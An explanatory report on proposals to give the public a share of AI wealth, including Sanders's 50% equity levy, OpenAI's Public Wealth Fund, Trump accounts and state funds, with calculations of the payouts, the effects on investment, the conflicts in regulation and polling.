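The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year:

$7 trillion × 5% ÷ 340 million residents = about $1,030 each

That matches the senator's promise of more than $1,000, though the bill also lets the government spend the money on health care, education and housing. An average household would receive about $2,600. By the earlier break-even calculation, the average household in the bottom half would lose $5,500 if AI moved 5% of GDP from wages to profits, so the payment would cover a little under half of the loss.

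Savers would pay part of the levy. AI makes up 24% of an S&P 500 fund if one counts the chip makers and a third of the value of the large cloud companies, so the levy would take about 12% of a saver's balance in the fund. Each resident's share of the public fund would be worth about $20,600. A single person would therefore gain overall if they had less than about $172,000 in the index fund, and most Americans own far less than that.

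The 5% payout would be hard to raise in cash. Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, notes that many of the most valuable AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, make no profit. NVIDIA is very profitable, but it pays less than 1% of its market value in dividends each year. The fund would have to sell shares to pay most of the $350 billion. If it sold 5% of its holdings each year, its 50% stake in each company would shrink to about 30% after ten years, and the public would lose much of the control that the bill is also meant to provide.

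The payment would also change with share prices. A fund that owned half of NVIDIA would have lost $580 billion when the company's shares crashed in November, enough to reduce the yearly payment by $85 per person.

The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

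### What have the AI companies and the White House proposed?

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund could invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and distribute its returns directly to citizens. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that OpenAI did not specify where the money would come from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "early and exploratory".

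Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had earlier suggested a yearly levy on large companies of 2.5% of their market value, payable in shares. This would give the public about 22% of each company after ten years and half after 27, if the fund sold nothing. Sanders's office estimates that the companies he has in mind are worth about $14 trillion, so the levy would bring in $350 billion from them in the first year. That is as much as Sanders's fund would pay out, but Altman's levy would leave existing owners with most of their shares for many years.

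The equity stakes under discussion in Washington are much smaller. According to Munis, Altman told Sanders that he agreed the public should own shares in AI companies but could not support 50%. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes talks about a 5% stake, which would be worth $43 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation.

President Trump suggested in June that AI companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the American public. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies would donate the shares voluntarily and that industry sources expected stakes of 1% to 5%. The administration would probably need permission from Congress to hold the shares. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put the money into investment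 accounts for children.

The federal government already owns shares in other industries. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, including investments in Intel and U.S. Steel. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, adds IBM to the list. In February 2025, Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund, but the government has not created one. Different agencies hold the shares, and any income goes to the government with no set purpose. Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds, sees no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people who lose work.

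Anthropic has suggested policies but has not offered any shares. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI among nine kinds of policy worth studying, but only for a scenario in which AI spreads fast and many people may lose their jobs. It also mentions a British proposal for an "AI Bond", which would invest in the AI industry and spread the returns across the country. In June 2026 the company published a framework for three levels of unemployment. Fortune (2026) reports that sovereign wealth funds and shared equity appear only at the third level, an "unprecedented" rate somewhere above 10%.

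Sanders writes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that Anthropic has proposed such funds. This overstates the company's position, because the 2025 list says that the ideas are not necessarily Anthropic's own.

### Accounts for children and funds run by states

The United States has already begun to give some of its citizens capital through "Trump accounts", which Congress created in 2025. The government deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and families can add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and the child generally can't withdraw it before turning 18.

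Because the accounts hold index funds, they already include AI companies. But their value will depend mostly on what parents can afford to add.

| Value at 18, after inflation | 4% yearly return | 7% yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Government deposit only | $2,000 | $3,400 |
| Deposit plus $5,000 a year from the family | $130,000 | $173,000 |

A child whose parents add the maximum will have more than 50 times as much as a child whose parents add nothing. Bessent's plan could narrow this gap if every child received the same amount. A 5% stake in OpenAI, divided among the roughly 73 million Americans under 18, would give each about $580, but it would not help a parent who loses a job now.

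States could also create public funds without waiting for Congress. Joseph Blasi, a Rutgers University sociologist best known for his work on employee ownership, has proposed this. According to the bill summary, there are already six state sovereign wealth funds, with $300 billion between them. Alaska's holds nearly a third of that. Texas and New Mexico have used theirs mainly to pay for education.

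Most of this money came from oil, gas and minerals. A state without them would have to find another source, such as a tax on data centres or part of its ordinary revenue. The tax might bring in less than expected, because companies can build data centres in another state. If a state of 10 million people saved $1 billion a year for 20 years and earned 4%, it would have about $30 billion, enough to pay each resident $119 a year.

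### Could the government borrow to buy shares?

Shares have usually earned more than governments pay in interest. If the United States borrowed $1 trillion at 2% after inflation and earned 5% on shares, it would gain $30 billion a year without raising taxes. To replace 10% of pay this way, it would need to borrow $43 trillion.

The gain is a reward for taking risk. If shares fell by 53%, as they do in Norway's AI stress test, the government would lose $530 billion and still owe the whole $1 trillion. Taxpayers would have to cover the loss at a time when many of them might be out of work.

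The Kent Clark Center's *Sovereign Wealth Funds* asked American finance professors whether a sovereign wealth fund would be substantially better for citizens than reducing the public debt. Of the 33 who answered, 23 disagreed and none agreed. John Cochrane objected that the government was badly placed "to run a debt-financed hedge fund". Jonathan Parker noted that other countries save to build their funds. Matteo Maggiori said he would once have supported issuing safe debt to buy riskier assets, but thought American debt was now too high.

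The survey appears to date from 2024, and its other question was about a fund for infrastructure, new technology and strategic industries. It is good evidence of what these economists think about borrowing, but not of what they would think about a levy paid in shares.

The next table compares what the proposals could pay each year. It uses a 4% payout rate, except for borrowing, where it shows the gain after interest.

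| Proposal | Size of the fund | Yearly payment per resident | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's levy | $7 trillion | $820 ($1,030 at the bill's 5%) | Bill introduced in June 2026 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $5 | Talks reported in July 2026 |
| Existing federal stakes | $27 billion | $3 | Owned, but not in a fund |
| Anthropic's ideas | No figure | None | Suggestions for study |
| Trump accounts | $1,000 per eligible child | None before 18 | In operation |
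| State funds | $300 billion in six states | $35 if shared nationally | In operation |
| Borrowing | $1 trillion | $88 | Hypothetical |

Only the Sanders levy would pay an amount most households would notice, but it would provide only about a fifth of the $32.5 trillion needed to replace 10% of pay.

### Is it better to own shares or to tax profits?

Universal basic capital gives everyone a stake in productive assets, rather than cash as a basic income does. Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* describes universal basic capital as "pre-distribution", in which people own part of the economy from the start, so the government needs to redistribute less income later.

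The public's stake could be held in a collective fund or in personal accounts. With Sanders's $7 trillion in a collective fund, each American would have a claim on about $1,030 a year. If the same money were divided into personal accounts, each person would have $20,600 of shares. That would cover almost five months' pay for a worker who lost a $50,000 job, if the rules allowed withdrawals, but a worker who spent it all would get no more income from it.

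In *Is Capitalism Obsolete?* (2017), Giacomo Corneo, an economist at the Free University of Berlin, proposed a public fund that would hold shares from around the world and pay every citizen an equal "social dividend". The high returns on shares go mainly to people who are already rich, and a state can collect some of those returns for everyone else. A state can also wait for prices to recover after a crash more easily than a family can.

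One argument for public share ownership is that it can raise money without deterring investment the way a profit tax can. Suppose a company can spend $100 on a machine that would earn $8 a year, and investors want at least $7. If the government taxes the whole $8 at 21%, investors are left with $6.32 and the company doesn't buy the machine. If there is no tax but the government already owns half the company, the company can sell new shares to pay for the machine. The buyers get $7 a year and the existing shareholders get the remaining $1, half of which goes to the public.

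Korinek and Lockwood (2026), who study how governments should raise money as AI reduces the role of work, make this argument more generally. Taxing the ordinary return to capital discourages saving and investment, while public shareholdings can provide revenue without that effect. The shareholdings also work as insurance, because their returns would probably rise if AI transforms the economy, just as governments lose the taxes they now collect from workers. If AI stalls, the returns are modest, but people keep their wages.

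Even so, they see public shareholdings as a supplement. They would rather raise revenue from taxes on consumption and on rents (the part of profit above what it takes to attract investment), as long as people still do most of the consuming. They also note that companies can already deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, so the existing corporate tax nearly exempts the ordinary return. Many companies would therefore still buy the machine, so public ownership has less of an advantage than the example suggests.

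A tax on profits could raise a similar amount. If AI moved 5% of GDP from wages to profits, raising the tax on those new profits from 21% to about 43% would bring in an extra $350 billion a year, as much as Sanders's fund would pay out. The government wouldn't need to choose companies, vote their shares or decide when to sell. But it would get nothing from a company that reports no profit, even if its shares were already worth a great deal.

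Cash payments also reach people sooner than payouts from a fund. A government that raised 1% of GDP a year could immediately start giving every resident about $940 a year. If it invested the money at 4% instead, the fund would take about 18 years to reach the size needed to pay out as much, but could then keep paying without new contributions. For workers who may lose their jobs within five years, a tax with cash payments seems clearly better. A fund is more useful for people who are now children, and its value depends on later governments leaving it alone.

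### Would a levy in shares drive investors away?

Critics of the Sanders bill expect it to weaken American AI companies and push them abroad, according to The Center Square. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, also lists objections based on property rights.

In economic theory, a one-time surprise levy does little harm because investors can't undo what they have already built. Korinek and Lockwood think it would be better than taxing the ordinary return on capital every year, but they consider it impractical because investors who have seen one levy will fear another.

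Under the Sanders bill, investors would know that another levy was coming, because each new company would lose half its shares once it grew large enough. Suppose a start-up needs $1 billion and has a one-in-five chance of becoming worth $6 billion. Its expected value is $1.2 billion, so investors might fund it. A 50% levy on success would cut the expected value to $600 million, and they would not fund it. A 5% levy would leave the expected value at $1.14 billion.

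To stop companies from escaping the levy by moving abroad, the bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters but kept its managers in the United States or kept most of the same shareholders. This protects the levy on existing companies better than it protects future investment, because a founder could start the next company in another country.

It is unclear whether the bill is constitutional. The Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation, but a tax requires no compensation. The bill therefore depends on courts accepting that a transfer of half a company is a tax. Voluntary donations would avoid the problem but bring in little. Buying shares would also avoid it, but the government would have to pay the full market price.

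Sanders replies that the public has already contributed the training data, mostly without giving permission or receiving payment. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, counters that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, likewise finds that AI companies are very different from the industries that financed those funds. The training data may justify some payment to the public, but it doesn't explain why the public should receive half of every company, including one that makes robots or rents out computers.

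### Can a government regulate companies it owns?

Sanders wants the public to have power as well as income. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares. No more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment while keeping the fund solvent. In his newspaper article, Sanders also called for the government to have equal representation on each company's board.

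Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that this would give politicians great control over AI companies and a strong reason never to let them fail. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still rescue a company in other ways, and it might face more pressure to do so if voters relied on the dividend.

DeHaven warns that a government with a stake in AI companies can't remain neutral, because it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) is much closer to the senator's position, but it similarly objects that public ownership ties the public interest to the companies' profits and share prices. If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, the Sanders fund would lose $700 billion and each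 resident would lose about $100 a year, so voters might oppose the rule even though it protected them.

Governments already have some of this conflict, because they tax the same profits and public pension funds own the same shares. A country can reduce the conflict by separating the fund's managers from the regulators and limiting the size of the fund's stakes, as Norway does. A fund that exists only to provide income could also hold non-voting shares.

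These limits address most of the objection to a small passive stake, but not the objection to the Sanders bill, which would make the same commissioners responsible for protecting both the public and the fund. A government can pass laws to make AI safer without owning shares in AI companies. Nolan quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce extreme risks from AI, as saying that neither Sanders nor the White House had settled the basic questions of governance.

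### What if AI shares crash?

The Sanders fund would at first hold only shares in AI companies. If those shares fell by 53%, the yearly payment would drop from $1,030 to about $480. When asked about unprofitable companies, Sanders said Americans could not lose money because "We're not buying it. We're getting it."

That is true of the federal budget, apart from any tax lost when the companies shrink, but less true of a household that depends on the payment or a saver whose retirement account gave up shares to the fund. Averaging the fund's value over several years, as Alaska does, would make the payment fall more slowly.

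The fund could also sell some of its AI shares and buy shares in other companies, making it more like the diversified fund that OpenAI proposed. Suppose the fund kept 30% of its money in AI and those shares doubled while the rest kept the same value. The payment would rise to about $1,340, compared with $2,060 if the whole fund were in AI. Diversification protects people against an AI crash but gives them less if AI companies do well and workers do badly. The safer fund seems the better choice for a payment that families use to meet their bills.

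### Who would be left out?

An American fund would pay Americans, although AI also threatens jobs elsewhere. If AI rests on the "collective knowledge of humanity", as Sanders argues, people in other countries have as good a claim to its returns as Americans do. Divided among the world's 8.2 billion people, the $350 billion payout would come to about $43 each.

Foreigners would also pay part of the levy. They own about 32% of listed American shares, so if they own the same proportion of AI companies, they would contribute about $2.2 trillion of the $7 trillion. Norway's fund would lose half its NVIDIA holding, worth around $6,000 per Norwegian in June. South Korean and Japanese pension reserves would lose shares too, and their members would receive nothing in return.

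Other governments can build their own funds. Schena reports that Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have begun to include AI-focused funds in their long-term plans. Foreign governments can buy American shares at market prices, but they can't impose a levy on American companies, and poor countries have little money to invest. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) says that its principles are meant to apply worldwide, though its proposals are for the United States.

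Companies could share their gains across borders voluntarily. Korinek and Lockwood mention windfall clauses, in which an AI company promises in advance to share its wealth broadly. Such a promise could include workers in India or the Philippines, but the company would have to be willing to make it. None of the American proposals offers these workers a guaranteed payment.

### What do Americans think?

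Verasight polled 1,690 American adults about the levy between 18 and 29 June for *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), and the results drew wide coverage in July. It asked some respondents a version of the question that named Sanders and the others a version that did not.

According to Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan*, people given the second version were told that a recent bill from Sanders would "require artificial intelligence companies to transfer 50% of their stock" to a fund belonging to the public, then asked whether they supported or opposed the idea.

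| Group | Support without Sanders's name | Support with his name |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 69% | 64% |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% |

In the version without his name, 82% of Democrats and 77% of independents also supported the levy. Verasight's margin of error for the whole sample is 2.8 percentage points. If each version went to half the sample, the margin for each is about 4 points, so the drop from 69% to 64% could be due to chance. The larger drop among Republicans is probably not due to chance.

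Support is broad even in the less favourable version. But the question about Sanders's bill described a transfer from AI companies without mentioning that savers own part of them, that new companies would also have to pay, or that the payment would be about $1,000 a year. Those details might change people's minds in either direction.
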